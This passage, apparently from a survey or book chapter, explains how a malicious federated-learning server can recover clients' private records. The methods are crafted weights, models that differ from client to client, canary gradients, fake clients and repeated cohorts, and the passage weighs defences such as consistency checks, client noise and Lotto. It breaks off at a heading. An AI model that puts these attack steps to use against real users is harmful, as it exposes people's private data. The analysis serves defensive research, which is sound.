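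In *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl and colleagues instead gave every neuron the same weights but staggered the biases, so that neighbouring neurons were active for nearly the same records. If one neuron is active for exactly one record more than its neighbour, subtracting their gradients isolates that record. In the example, suppose a second neuron is active only for (7, 1), with gradients of (1.4, 0.2) and 0.2. Subtracting these from the first neuron's gradients of (2.0, 1.2) and 0.4 leaves (0.6, 1.0) and 0.2, and dividing the former by the latter gives (3, 5). This also works for records in the middle of the batch. However, the server had to know roughly how the clients' data were distributed to space the biases, and the attack inserted an extra layer at the front of the model.

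### Cutting the batch into slices

Diana and colleagues replaced this prior knowledge with a search. The points where $w \cdot x + b = 0$ form a plane (a line if records have two values, a hyperplane if they have more than three), and the neuron is active for records on one side of it. Changing the bias slides the plane without turning it. With weights (1, 0) and a bias of −5, a neuron is active for records whose first value exceeds 5, so only for (7, 1). With a bias of −2 it is active for both records, so the slice between the two planes contains (3, 5).

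With a layer of 1,000 neurons, the server can place 1,000 parallel planes per round. It needs to know only the range of possible values, and it first spaces the planes evenly across that range. If neighbouring neurons have matching gradients, the slice between their planes contains no records, and the server ignores it from then on. In the next round, the server places all its planes inside the occupied slices.

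The subtraction works only if a record contributes to both neurons equally or in a known proportion. That depends on the later layers, which the server also controls. In the 2025 attack, the server sets the last layer's biases to $10^{25}$. These are so large that nothing else the model computes affects its output, so every class gets the same probability whatever the record.

The team compared its search against trap weights on ImageNet photographs and on HARUS, a dataset of smartphone motion-sensor records with 561 measurements each. The table shows the share of records recovered in ordinary single-precision arithmetic.

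| Batch | Rounds | Trap weights | 2025 search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 ImageNet images | 1 | 40% | 1% |
| 128 ImageNet images | 10 | 66% | 100% |
| 1,024 ImageNet images | 10 | 3% | 99.7% |
| 4,096 HARUS records | 10 | 0.6% | 71% |
| 4,096 HARUS records | 50 | 2% | 99.9% |

With double precision, the search recovered all 1,024 images in 10 rounds. Trap weights work better than this search when the server has only one round and the batch is small.

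A serious weakness of the 2025 search is that it can't tell a slice with one record from a slice with two. It keeps dividing every occupied slice down to a minimum width the attacker chooses. If two records lie closer together than that, the attacker gets a blend of them. A blend of two census records can be harder to spot than a blend of two photographs, because it may look like an ordinary person's record.

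### Certifying that a record is real

*No More Guessing*, by the same four researchers, addresses this, and its attack includes a test of whether a slice holds a single record. The server gives the later layers positive weights and biases, which keeps all their ReLUs active. The rest of the network is then a fixed linear function, so the server can calculate exactly how strongly each first-layer neuron affects the output and correct for the differences before subtracting.

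After the subtraction, each slice yields a vector that is the sum of its records, each scaled by a multiplier that depends on the model's error for that record. The server draws new random output weights every round, so the multipliers change. The vector from a slice with one record stays on the same line every round, but with two records the multipliers change by different factors, so the vector turns. For the two toy records, the vector is (2.0, 1.2) when both multipliers are 0.2. If they change to 0.1 and 0.3, it becomes (2.4, 0.8), which is not a multiple of the first vector, so the slice must hold more than one record.

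In the full test, the server cuts each occupied slice again with at least three planes, two at its edges and one or more inside. It then checks whether the old vector is a weighted sum of the new ones, meaning that it lies in the subspace they span. Suppose the new cut separates the toy records. The new vectors are (0.3, 0.5) and (2.1, 0.3), and twice the first plus two thirds of the second gives exactly the old vector, (2.0, 1.2). The server therefore counts both records as certified and uses no more planes on them.

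The researchers prove that the test is right with probability 1 if the records in the slice are linearly independent. That requires each record to have at least as many values as there are records in the slice. With three records in the toy slice, almost any two new vectors would pass the test, including a blend.

The server still lacks the target, the value the model is learning to predict. It can compute the model's prediction from the recovered record, and it knows the multiplier, which reflects the error. With squared error and a batch of two, the multiplier is the prediction minus the target. If the crafted model predicts 4.0 for the record (3, 5) and the multiplier is 0.2, the target is 3.8. For classification, the server tries each possible label and keeps the one that fits best.

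### How much it recovers

The main experiment used ACS Income, a set of US census records for predicting a person's income. One client held 2,048 records from California and trained a three-layer network with 1,000 neurons in the first layer. The attack recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds and certified them by round 12. The 2025 search needed 20 rounds, even though the researchers had given it the smallest gap between any two records, which a real attacker would not know.

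After four rounds, the older search had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records, more than the new attack, but it had also produced about 430 false ones, and the attacker could not tell the false records from the correct ones. The new attack produced no false records at any point in this experiment. When the researchers set the minimum width too high, the older search never recovered every record, and about 8% of its output remained false.

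The new attack also recovered the client's whole dataset of house sales in King County, Washington, in 10 rounds. The older search, with its width set too large, found at most 1,000 records and about 420 false ones. The new attack also recovered all of the client's small CIFAR-10 images. On HARUS, rounding errors kept both attacks from recovering everything. All these tests used double precision, which is more exact than most training arithmetic, and the certificate may be less reliable without it.

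### What the attack requires

The attack is built for full-batch FedSGD, because under FedAvg the planes move while the client trains and the certificate is no longer exact. In a test with 1,024 records and 30 rounds, when the client made one pass in batches of 512, the attacker recovered about 804 records correctly and also got 182 false ones. Five passes in batches of 128, or 40 local steps, reduced this to about 259 correct records and 27 false ones. Leaking a quarter of its patients' records would still be serious for a hospital. These runs used a small learning rate of 0.0001, which keeps the planes fairly still, and a server that sets the training parameters could deliberately choose a rate that small.

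It also takes about a dozen rounds with the same client and the same records, which is realistic for a hospital but not for a phone that takes part once. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) removed this requirement. The attack finds a record that is alone at some neuron and recovers it by division. It then subtracts that record's contribution from all the other neurons, which leaves further records alone, and repeats the process. Error-correcting codes for lost data work on the same principle. Removing the outer records exposes the inner ones, so the ceiling on trap weights doesn't apply. The attack recovered 98% of a batch of 300 in a single FedSGD round, without any sample of similar data, and every recovered record came with its label and a certificate.

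The first layer has to be fully connected, which rules out most image models in their normal form. Convolutional networks start by sliding small filters over the image and have fully connected layers only near the end. There, the division returns only the intermediate values that reach the layer. A server can set the filters to pass the image through unchanged. With this method, Diana and colleagues recovered over 98% of a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images from a small convolutional network, but the pooling and strides in larger networks discard part of the image. *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead recovers the intermediate values and then looks for the most compressible image that could have produced them. This needs no change to the architecture but recovers the image only approximately.

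Secure aggregation offers limited protection. Diana and colleagues argue that it turns the cohort's data into one larger batch, from which the server could recover all the records without knowing whose they are. The same clients must return with the same data every round for this to work, unless the server sends different models to different clients or fills the cohort with fake clients. The only robust defence they know of is for clients to add noise to their own updates, which somewhat reduces accuracy. They did not test this defence, and *No More Guessing* leaves the effect of such protections to future work.

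### What a client could notice

Both attacks by Diana's team assume that no client checks the weights. A client that did would find that every neuron in the first layer has the same weights. Training doesn't produce such a layer, because neurons normally learn to respond to different things.

Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, turned this observation into automatic checks. For each fully connected layer, the client measures how far apart the neurons' weights are, whether the weight table has an unusually low rank, and whether the biases are sorted or evenly spaced. They did not test either of the attacks by Diana's team, but a layer of identical neurons has zero distance between neurons and a rank of one, so it should fail these checks immediately. *No More Guessing* describes its attack as harder to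 detect than the 2025 version because the later layers can change every round and look realistic, but this does not hide the first layer. The server could shuffle the first layer's neurons and rescale their weights, without moving any plane, to evade the checks on distance and sorting, but the rank would still be one.

Garov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2023), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, had already concluded that handcrafted weights are too easy to spot. For example, turning the filters of ResNet-18 into pass-throughs changes 98% of its weights. They also proposed a gradient check, D-SNR, to detect attacks that suppress the gradients of all but one record in a batch. D-SNR divides the largest single-record gradient in a layer by the sum of all the others, and a high value suggests an attack.

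The same paper's attack, SEER, avoids both kinds of evidence by training the malicious weights instead of writing them by hand. The server picks a property that usually singles out one image, such as being the brightest in the batch. It then trains the shared model together with a secret decoder, using similar data of its own. The decoder cancels the gradients of all the other images and reconstructs the chosen one. The gradient looks normal to the client because the separation happens only inside the decoder.

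SEER recovered a recognisable image from 88% to 99% of batches of 512 CIFAR images, and D-SNR flagged none of its successes in a comparison with earlier attacks. In exchange for this stealth, SEER recovers only one approximate image per batch, whereas Diana's attacks recover every record exactly. Preparing SEER also took up to seven days on a graphics processor for small images and 14 for ImageNet.

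Later work is more sceptical about SEER. Wang and Li (2025), in *Hear No Evil*, point out that it depends on batch normalisation, which links the images in a batch. Without that link, the model can't tell which image is brightest, and the chance of singling out exactly one falls to about 37%. They add that newer architectures have largely dropped batch normalisation and that several local training steps overwrite the server's changes to the model. They conclude that malicious servers of this kind pose no serious threat in practice. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, judge attacks with crafted models effective but easy to detect, and advise clients to check both the architecture and the weights.

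Carletti and colleagues also detected SEER by having the client compare each new model with the last one it trained, using its own data. A SEER model performs much worse and produces unusually small gradients. Together, their checks detected SEER and three other attacks in every configuration they tried. False alarms were mostly rare, but in two set-ups with ten clients they affected 34% and 24% of honest rounds. More cautious thresholds cut this to about 4%. However, the researchers ran the attacks as published, and a server that knew about the checks could train its weights to pass them.

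How well these checks protect users also depends on who controls the client software. A hospital can install its own software and refuse a suspicious model. On a phone, the company that operates the server usually also writes the client software, so a check protects users against an intruder on the server but not against the company itself.

The newest attack, by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, is even harder to detect by inspecting the model. It works mainly through the biases of the first layer, so a check for identical neurons may find nothing wrong. It also works without tampering, and recovered 94% to 100% of ImageNet batches of up to 128 images from honestly trained networks with a fully connected first layer. A client that uses such a network with FedSGD cannot protect its data by inspecting the weights. It would have to change what it sends, by taking many local steps or adding noise.

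## The server sends clients different models

Secure aggregation should stop attacks on individual updates by preventing the server from seeing any one client's update. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021) that a malicious server can still obtain one by sending different models to different clients in the same round, which they call model inconsistency.

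A secure aggregation protocol is proven to reveal nothing to the server about the inputs beyond their sum. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with an honest client's input. In federated learning, however, each client computes its input from the weights the server sends, so the server can shape every input without altering the protocol. Bonawitz and colleagues, and later Bell and colleagues, proved their protocols secure even against a malicious server. Pasquini and colleagues adopt the same threat model and contradict neither proof, because both proofs cover only the addition of the inputs, not the training that produces them.

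### Silencing everyone but the target

In gradient suppression, the simpler of their two attacks, the server sends the real model to one target and a version that cannot learn to all the other clients. This version usually relies on the ReLU neurons from the last section, which produce no gradient while they are inactive. If every weight $w$ is zero and the bias $b$ is −1, the sum $w \cdot x + b$ is −1 for any record, so the neuron stays inactive. Engineers call this fault a "dying ReLU", and it sometimes develops by accident.

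In a plain network, the server only needs to make the first layer output zero and ensure that no later bias is positive. Many modern networks rescale the values before each ReLU, and in these the server can set the scale and shift to zero. It can also attack networks without ReLUs by setting the last layer's weights to zero and making the layer before it output zero, so that only the last layer's biases still receive a gradient. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, these biases are 1,000 of about 25 million parameters, so the server can ignore them.

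Suppose C is the target in the toy round. A and B train on the silenced model and return 0 and 0 instead of 2 and 4. C returns 9 as before, so the sum is 9, which is C's update. A bigger cohort doesn't hide C's update any better, because with 5,000 phones the sum would be 4,999 zeros plus one real update. A better protocol doesn't help either, because even if a fully trustworthy third party collected the updates and told the server only the total, that total would still be C's update.

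Running many local steps weakened the attacks in the last section, but a silenced model stays unchanged however many steps a client runs. Its gradient is zero at the first step, so the weights don't move and the gradient is zero at every later step too. In some versions of FedAvg, clients return their final weights instead of the change. A and B then return exactly the weights the server sent them, and the server subtracts those weights from the sum.

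Since the recovery follows from arithmetic, Pasquini and colleagues give no success rate for it. They ran Geiping's gradient matching on the recovered gradients and show examples of the images it reconstructed from two datasets. After isolating an update, the server must still reconstruct the data from it, and gradient matching mostly fails on current image models. But the server can also send the target a crafted model, which lets it use the exact methods from the last section despite secure aggregation.

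The attack needs only one round and no knowledge of the clients' data, so it works on a phone that participates only once. An earlier method by Lam and colleagues for undoing secure aggregation required the server to send the same weights every round and to have some side information about the clients' participation. It also required every client to train on the same data each time.

Gradient suppression is easy for A and B to notice because their gradients are zero everywhere, which practically never happens in honest training. C, the victim, sees only an ordinary model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that clients with a zero gradient should refuse to continue. Too few clients would then remain for the protocol to finish, so C's update would stay hidden. If the server accepts a less exact result, it can avoid this detection by sending A and B a well-trained model, which produces small gradients,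 and C an untrained one, whose large gradient dominates the sum.

### Asking one client a yes-or-no question

The second attack, the canary gradient, leaves nearly all of the model working. The server chooses a few weights, which in the experiments are one scale and one shift in one of the last layers. In the target's copy, it trains the preceding layers so that the ReLU after these two weights is active only if the batch contains something the server is looking for. In every other client's copy, it sets both weights to zero, so that ReLU is never active. The entries for those two weights in the summed update then come from the target alone, while most of the sum still mixes the cohort's updates as usual.

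The toy round can illustrate this if the model has a second number that serves as the canary. If C has the property, the updates might be (2, 0), (4, 0) and (9, 0.3), with a sum of (15, 0.3). If C doesn't have it, the sum is (15, 0). The server can't tell how the 15 breaks down, but it can tell from the second number whether C has the property.

Pasquini and colleagues tested whether the canary could detect one particular image in the target client's batch, using ResNet-20, a small image network. The server needs that image and a "shadow" dataset of other images, which it uses to train the canary not to respond when the target image is absent. The researchers tried all six ways of using one of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as the clients' data and another as the shadow data, and repeated the test with 50 target images. They also replaced the network's batch normalisation with another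 kind of normalisation, because the batch statistics that clients return would have made the attack trivial.

Under FedSGD, the canary was correct about 99% of the time for batches of up to 128 images, and more than 96% of the time in the worst setting. Under FedAvg, local training could overwrite the canary, but accuracy stayed around 97% in the worst case with batches of 64 and a learning rate of 0.001. Lowering the learning rate, which the server can set, reduced the loss of accuracy further.

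All the errors were false alarms. The canary never missed an image that was there, so a negative result is much more reliable than a positive one. The researchers tested each batch once with the image and once without it, so an accuracy of 99% means a false alarm in about 2% of the batches without it. If a server tests 1,000 clients for an image that only one of them has, it should get one correct alarm and about 20 false ones. But the false alarms come from images that resemble the target, which may also interest an attacker.

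In principle the server could test for broader properties, such as whether a client's photos show red cars, though the experiments covered only individual images. It could also plant several canaries in one round to run more tests or test more clients.

The alarm for zero gradients does not catch this attack. The two weights are about 0.0007% of the network, and silencing them hardly affects the model's performance. As training proceeds, honest gradients contain more zeros, so two extra ones don't stand out.

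### Does secure aggregation still help?

Pasquini and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation, as systems have combined it with federated learning, adds no security against a malicious server and offers only a "false sense of security". This is correct for a single chosen client, because the server can recover that client's whole update in one round and knows whose it is.

Secure aggregation makes mass surveillance slow and conspicuous, but it does little to protect a person the operator has singled out. Without it, a server can read all 5,000 updates in a round and leave no trace. With it, a server using gradient suppression can read only one full update per round, so reading 5,000 clients takes 5,000 rounds, about as many as a long training run. In each round, 4,999 phones receive a useless model that their software could detect or record. Canaries scale better because each target needs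 only a few weights, but the server can answer only one question with each canary.

Secure aggregation also still works against an honest-but-curious server, which sends every client the same model and sees only their combined updates. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues describe it as protection against this kind of server in *DisAgg*, their paper on a newer aggregation protocol. This protection is useful in practice because an employee who browses the server's logs, or an intruder who copies them, finds no individual updates there. They would have to interfere with a live round to get any.

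### Masks that depend on the model

Pasquini and colleagues propose two ways to make sure every client has received the same model. In one, each client signs a hash of its model (a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes) and sends it to the other clients through the server. A client that finds a mismatch stops. This can require an additional round of communication, which is a problem when phones may go offline.

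The better repair builds the comparison into the masks. In the original protocol, each pair of clients derives its mask from a shared secret $s_{ij}$ alone. In the repaired version, the mask also depends on the weights $\Theta_i$ that the client received:

$$y_i = v_i + \sum_{j > i} F(s_{ij}, \Theta_i) - \sum_{j < i} F(s_{ij}, \Theta_i)$$

Here $v_i$ is client $i$'s update, $y_i$ is the message it sends, and $F$ is a pseudorandom function. $F$ returns the same mask for the same inputs and an unrelated mask if either input changes. Two clients with the same model still get matching masks, but if their models differ, the masks no longer cancel.

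The table applies this to the attack on C. A and B received the same model, so their shared mask of 7 still cancels, but their masks with C no longer match the ones C subtracts.

| Client | Model | Update | Message, ordinary masks | Message, masks tied to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Silenced | 0 | 0 + 7 + 3 = 10 | 0 + 7 + 20 = 27 |
| B | Silenced | 0 | 0 − 7 + 5 = −2 | 0 − 7 + 11 = 4 |
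| C | Real | 9 | 9 − 3 − 5 = 1 | 9 − 3 − 5 = 1 |
| Sum | | 9 | 9 | 32 |

The server now gets 32 and cannot tell how much of that is leftover mask. No client has to raise an alarm, and the protocol needs no extra messages. This also stops the canary, since the target's copy of the model differs from everyone else's. Both repairs depend on a trustworthy directory of the clients' public keys. The original protocols already need one, because a server could otherwise fill the cohort with its own clients.

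The comparison should cover the training settings as well as the weights. Under FedAvg the server also sets the learning rate, and a client that trains with a learning rate of zero returns a zero update. A server could therefore suppress updates without altering the weights it sends, unless the mask or hash also depends on the settings.

### What noise still protects

Differential privacy doesn't require detecting the attack, but its protection depends on who adds the noise. In the central version, the server adds it, and a malicious server can leave it out. Pasquini and colleagues note that the central version was the one used in practice when they wrote.

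The formal guarantee still holds if the clients add the noise themselves. In the distributed scheme from the first section, the clipping limit is 5 and each client adds noise with variance 12. A and B now return zero updates but still add their noise, so the server receives C's clipped update of 5 plus noise with a standard deviation of 6. The privacy loss is still about 0.35 in zCDP. Differential privacy already allows for an attacker who knows everyone else's data, so replacing that data with zeros doesn't change the calculation. The noise also makes the canary less reliable, because its entries are no longer exactly zero when the answer is no.

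C loses the extra cover of the other clients' real updates, which was never part of the privacy guarantee. As Pasquini and colleagues point out, whatever the server can still learn from the noisy sum now concerns C alone. With a strict privacy budget, this is very little. The attack does more damage in a system with a large epsilon, which relies more on the other clients' updates to hide each client.

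### Consistency checks since the attack

Cryptographers have adopted the idea of tying masks to the model. *Flamingo* (2023), an aggregation protocol for training over many rounds, adds a hash of the received model to the seed of each pairwise mask. Other protocols have no pairwise masks, so they needed different solutions.

*RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) places several intermediate servers between the clients and the main server. The main server issues an authentication code that a client can verify only with the right model, and the intermediate servers pass it on. A client that receives mismatched codes stops taking part. The check works as long as one intermediate server and two clients are honest, but it adds some communication. According to the paper's comparison of earlier protocols, Flamingo can detect model inconsistency, but the original protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues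 and its successor by Bell and colleagues cannot.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) suggests a majority vote. Each client sends a hash of its model to a small committee of clients, which excludes anyone whose hash differs from the most common one. In gradient suppression the majority holds the silenced model, so the committee would exclude the target, which protects the target's update. However, the suggestion appears only in the paper's discussion, and the privacy proof covers an honest-but-curious server, which would never send out different models.

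*NOMAI* (Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, 2026) goes furthest. Committees of clients jointly compute the gradients on encoded data and an encoded model, so no client sees another's records or the server's weights. Before training starts, the committees compare their encoded models and abort if they differ. With a million users and a network of about a million weights, protection against malicious parties requires around five seconds of computing and up to 472 megabytes of traffic per machine for each training step, which is a lot for a phone. Because clients never see the weights, they also can't inspect them for signs of tampering.

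A consistency check shows that every client received the same model, but not that the server hasn't tampered with it. A server can still send everyone the same weights crafted to isolate records. It can also send everyone the same canary, although it then learns only that someone in the cohort has the property. Suimon, Koizumi and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning*, and add that some systems send different models on purpose. In personalised learning each client gets its own version, and in asynchronous learning clients start from versions of different ages.

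Suimon and colleagues' alternative leaves the models alone and restricts what the server can read from the sum. The server sees the total for a weight only if a minimum number of clients contributed a non-zero value. Gradient suppression then reveals nothing to the server, because only the target contributes a non-zero value. But to allow this count, each client tells the server which of its values are non-zero. If a canary is in a protected layer, that list already reveals what the attack is meant to find out. In the first section's word-count example, it would show which words a person had typed. Suimon and colleagues consider the exposed positions a minor threat and exclude property inference from their goals. They also protect only selected fully connected layers, whereas the canary in the experiments was in a normalisation layer.

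Two other proposals let clients check where the model came from. In *EIFL* (2026), the clients remove the masks and compute the aggregate themselves, which hides it from the server. That might suit a group of hospitals, but it is unlikely to suit a company that wants the model for its own product. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) lets clients verify both the aggregate and the initial model, provided that two servers do not collude. Ma and colleagues doubt that one organisation can realistically keep its own servers isolated from each other. Pasquini and colleagues observe that verifying the aggregate is not enough if the server alone then turns it into the next model. The clients have to verify that step too, or carry it out themselves.

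All of these are research designs, and there is little public evidence that deployed systems check for consistency. The best-documented case is Google's keyboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) names secure aggregation and distributed differential privacy as the protections that limited what the server could learn from uploads in Google's earlier system. It does not list a check that all phones had received the same model. Google may have had one, but phone owners could not have relied on it, because they had no way to verify what the server was doing. They could inspect only the software on their own device, and that took substantial effort. The question no longer arises in this form in Google's new system, because training now runs on protected hardware on the server side and phones no longer compute updates.

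## The server chooses who takes part

A server can isolate one client's update by filling the rest of the cohort with clients it controls. This works even if the server sends every client the same honest model and passes every consistency check from the last section. In the toy round, a server that controls A and B subtracts their combined 6 from the total of 15 to get C's update, 9.

Secure aggregation and client-added noise both assume that enough members of the cohort are honest, yet the server picks the cohort. Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lotto* that a mostly honest population doesn't guarantee an honest cohort. If 1% of 100,000 clients are compromised, the server has 1,000 colluding clients, more than enough to fill a cohort of a few hundred. These may include hacked phones and Sybils, which are fake clients that the server runs itself.

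### Thirty-four accomplices in a hundred

To isolate one client's update by subtraction, the server must control every other client in the cohort. It needs far fewer colluding clients if it exploits the way secure aggregation handles dropouts.

When a client drops out, its pairwise masks no longer cancel. The protocol by Bonawitz and colleagues handles this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into shares so that any $t$ of them restore it and fewer reveal nothing. Each client splits the key used to derive its pairwise masks and distributes the shares among the cohort. If the client drops out, the server collects $t$ shares from the others, restores the key and removes the masks.

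A dishonest server could claim that C has dropped out when C's message has arrived, then reconstruct C's key and remove the masks from the message. To prevent this, each client adds one more mask and splits the seed for that mask as well. The other clients will give the server shares of C's key if C has dropped out, or shares of C's seed if it has not, but never both.

The server can get around this rule by telling one group of clients that C has gone and another that C is still there. An honest client answers only one of the two requests, while an accomplice answers both. Suppose the cohort has $s$ members, of whom $x$ are accomplices. Each group then needs $t-x$ honest clients, and only $s-x$ are available, so the attack works if

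$$2(t-x) \le s-x, \quad\text{or}\quad x \ge 2t-s$$

With a cohort of 100 and a threshold of 67, the server needs 34 accomplices. The other 66 clients form two groups of 33, and either group's shares plus the accomplices' 34 reach the threshold. With a threshold of 90, the server would need 80 accomplices, but the round would fail if more than 10 clients dropped out, instead of more than 33.

A server that chooses clients freely can assemble such a cohort in every round, but honest random selection would almost never produce one. If each of the 100 members independently has a 1% chance of being an accomplice, the probability of 34 or more accomplices is about 3 in $10^{42}$.

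### Missing noise

Even below that threshold, accomplices can weaken distributed differential privacy by leaving out their share of the noise. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect on a model trained to recognise handwritten characters over 50 rounds, each using 70 clients chosen at random from 700. When 40% of the participants added no noise, epsilon reached 11.8 by the last round instead of the planned 6. At that level, one client's presence can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 130,000, rather than about 400.

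Forcing everyone to add noise would not solve the problem, because the server can subtract its accomplices' noise along with their updates.

In the worst case, every client but one is an accomplice, and only the honest client's own share of the noise protects it. In the toy round, this triples C's privacy loss, from 0.35 to 1.04 in zCDP. In a cohort of 100, the loss would be 100 times the planned amount.

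### Fake clients combined with crafted weights

Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues attacked a system with both defences in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023). Their server behaves normally in most rounds, which keeps the model useful and the attack inconspicuous. In occasional malicious rounds, it selects one target and fills the rest of the cohort with fake clients, which return zeros and add no noise. It also sends out a model with trap weights, the same group's method for isolating single records. The sum it receives is the target's update plus the target's small share of noise.

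This removes a protection that survived gradient suppression, in which the silenced clients still added their noise.

The researchers tested how many fake clients the attack needs. They used a cohort of 50, in which each real client held 20 small photographs, and counted how many of the target's records the server could separate from all the others.

| Fake clients in the cohort of 50 | Target's records isolated |
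|---|---|
| 49 | 87% |
| 48 | 80% |
| 45 | 63% |
| 40 | 40% |
| 30 | 25% |
| 20 | 13% |
| 10 or none | 0% |

The paper's text gives 95% for the case where the target stands alone, but its table lists 87%. Whichever figure is correct, an isolated record may not be recognisable. The average signal-to-noise ratio with 49 fake clients was 0.015, so most of what the server extracted was noise.

The server can reduce this noise by averaging. With trap weights, the same record often appears at many neurons (up to 70 of 1,000 in one test). Each copy carries different noise, so averaging 70 of them should shrink it about eightfold. The server doesn't know which copies belong together, so it discards the noisiest, sorts the rest into groups of similar images and averages each group. Boenisch and colleagues report that an attacker can often tell what the original data showed. They also recovered film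 reviews by replacing each noisy embedding with the nearest word in the vocabulary. This worked less well on reviews the model already classified correctly, because they produced almost no gradient.

The main image tests used little noise, however, with a planned total whose standard deviation was only a tenth of the clipping limit. By the formula from the first section, that gives a privacy loss of about 50 in zCDP per round even if all 100 clients are honest, and about 5,000 if only the target is. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the attack would succeed against a strict privacy budget. But if the noise is set to give a loss of 0.35 when all 100 clients are honest, a lone honest client still has a loss of about 35 in a single round, which guarantees almost no privacy.

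The operator of a real system can add fake clients to it. In a research project cited by Boenisch and colleagues, which was not an attack on users, Google staff placed 189 fake clients in the training of the Gboard keyboard. Boenisch and colleagues also suggest that two or three colluding employees might be enough to do this, since approving a change to a company's code takes roughly that many people.

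### Comparing one round with another

A server can also learn about a client without accomplices by selecting the same cohort twice, once with the client and once without it. Nguyen, Thai and colleagues (2022), in *Blockchain-based Secure Client Selection in Federated Learning*, call this the non-colluding version of their "biased selection attack". (The colluding version is the subtraction described at the start of this section.) In the toy round, the server first gets a sum of 15 from A, B and C. It then sends the same model to only A and B. Training is partly random, so they might now return 2.1 and 3.8 instead of 2 and 4. The server subtracts their sum, 5.9, from 15 and estimates C's update as 9.1.

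The researchers tested this with 50 clients, each holding about 1,000 photographs, and six clients took part in each round. They waited until the model had converged, so that it would barely change between the two rounds. Membership inference on the estimated model was right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and its accuracy reached 92% for one class of image.

The small cohort made the attack easier. In a cohort of thousands, small differences in the other clients' training would add up and could drown out the target's contribution, and the same phones would have to be available twice. Noise added by the clients still protects the target, because they draw new noise each round.

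That protection can fail if the noise repeats. Some newer training methods correlate the noise across rounds so that less of it builds up in the final model. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) describes a server that runs the same round twice with the same noise. One run includes the target and accomplices who send zeros, and the other includes only the accomplices. If C's clipped update is 5 and the noise is −3, the two results are 2 and −3, and subtracting the second from the first gives C's exact update. Even noise added inside trusted hardware is vulnerable if the operator can reset the hardware to an earlier state.

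With enough rounds, a server may be able to work out every client's update. Suppose the model stays fixed and the server sees a sum of 6 from clients A and B, 13 from B and C, and 11 from A and C. Then 6 + 11 − 13 = 4 is twice A's update, so A's update is 2, B's is 4, and C's is 9.

*Gradient Disaggregation* (Lam, Wei and colleagues, 2021) showed that the server can do this without knowing who took part in which round. It needs only a count of how often each device trained in each block of about ten rounds, the kind of statistic that operators collect to make sure training doesn't drain batteries. For each client, the attack searches for a pattern of participation that fits both the counts and the observed sums. In a simulation with 1,024 clients, 2,048 rounds were enough to recover every client's pattern.

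The attack needs at least as many rounds as there are clients. A million phones would require a million rounds, while training takes at most about 10,000. The attack also fails against hospitals that all take part in every round, because the server never gets sums from different groups to compare. This limits the attack to mid-sized populations in which only some clients train in each round.

The attack also works best if the server stops updating the model. When Lam and colleagues let the model update normally, with 100 clients and 200 rounds, they could still recover all the patterns if clients trained lightly with a learning rate of 0.001. At 0.01, the attack typically failed. Small changes in the clients' data mattered less. With a fixed model, the attack usually succeeded even when each client trained on a different random 90% of its data every round.

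*Securing Secure Aggregation* (So, Güler and colleagues, 2021) shows mathematically that honest random selection doesn't prevent this kind of attack. If each cohort is a fixed fraction of the population and the clients' models barely change, the server can almost certainly work out every model after about as many rounds as there are clients. The paper's remedy restricts which cohorts the server may form, so that the server can never isolate the sum of fewer than a chosen number of clients' models. This restriction slows training because fewer clients can take part in each round. The remedy assumes that the server follows the selection rules.

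### Clients draw lots

The system that Jiang and colleagues built, also called Lotto, takes the selection largely out of the server's hands. It depends on a key registry, an organisation independent of the server that issues each client a secret key and publishes the matching public key. A round then goes as follows:

1. The server announces the round number and the size of the population.
2. Each client feeds the round number and its secret key into a verifiable random function. This returns a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. There is only one valid number per key and round, so a client can't keep trying until it wins.
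3. The client volunteers only if its number is below a set limit. To fill 100 places from 100,000 clients, the limit lets through about 130, because some rounds would otherwise fall short.
4. The server picks 100 of these candidates at random and sends each of them the full list, with all the numbers and proofs.
5. The clients check the proofs against the public keys, sign the list and compare their signed copies. They quit if anything doesn't match.

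During secure aggregation, clients then exchange masks and shares only with others on that list, so the server can't add colluding clients later.

The server can still cheat by discarding honest candidates in step 4 instead of picking at random, which raises the expected share of accomplices by a factor of up to 1.3. It could also understate the population to make every client more likely to volunteer, so clients refuse to take part if the announced number is below a fixed minimum. With both limits in place, the chance of 34 accomplices in the earlier example is at most about 4 in $10^{36}$, by the formula in *Lotto*.

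Lotto also restores much of the lost privacy. In an analysis with 200,000 clients, 1,000 of them accomplices, and cohorts of 200, the total epsilon was 1.8, compared with 265 when the server chose freely. If the server made the draw itself with a public formula, epsilon would be 2.3, because the server could calculate in advance which rounds a target would be drawn for and keep the target in all of them.

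In tests with populations of 100 to 700 clients, Lotto lengthened a round by about 10% at most and added less than 1% to the network traffic. The clients' part of the round took up to 40% longer, but much of that extra time overlapped with waiting for others.

Many systems select clients for their speed or especially useful data rather than at random. Lotto approximates this by letting the server exclude the least suitable clients before a random draw. With a fifth of the clients excluded on each criterion, training was about as fast as with Oort, a leading selection method that offers no such protection. But a malicious server can use all its exclusions on honest clients. If 5% of the population are accomplices and the server may exclude three quarters of the population, the accomplices' share of the remaining clients can rise to 20%.

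### Who may register

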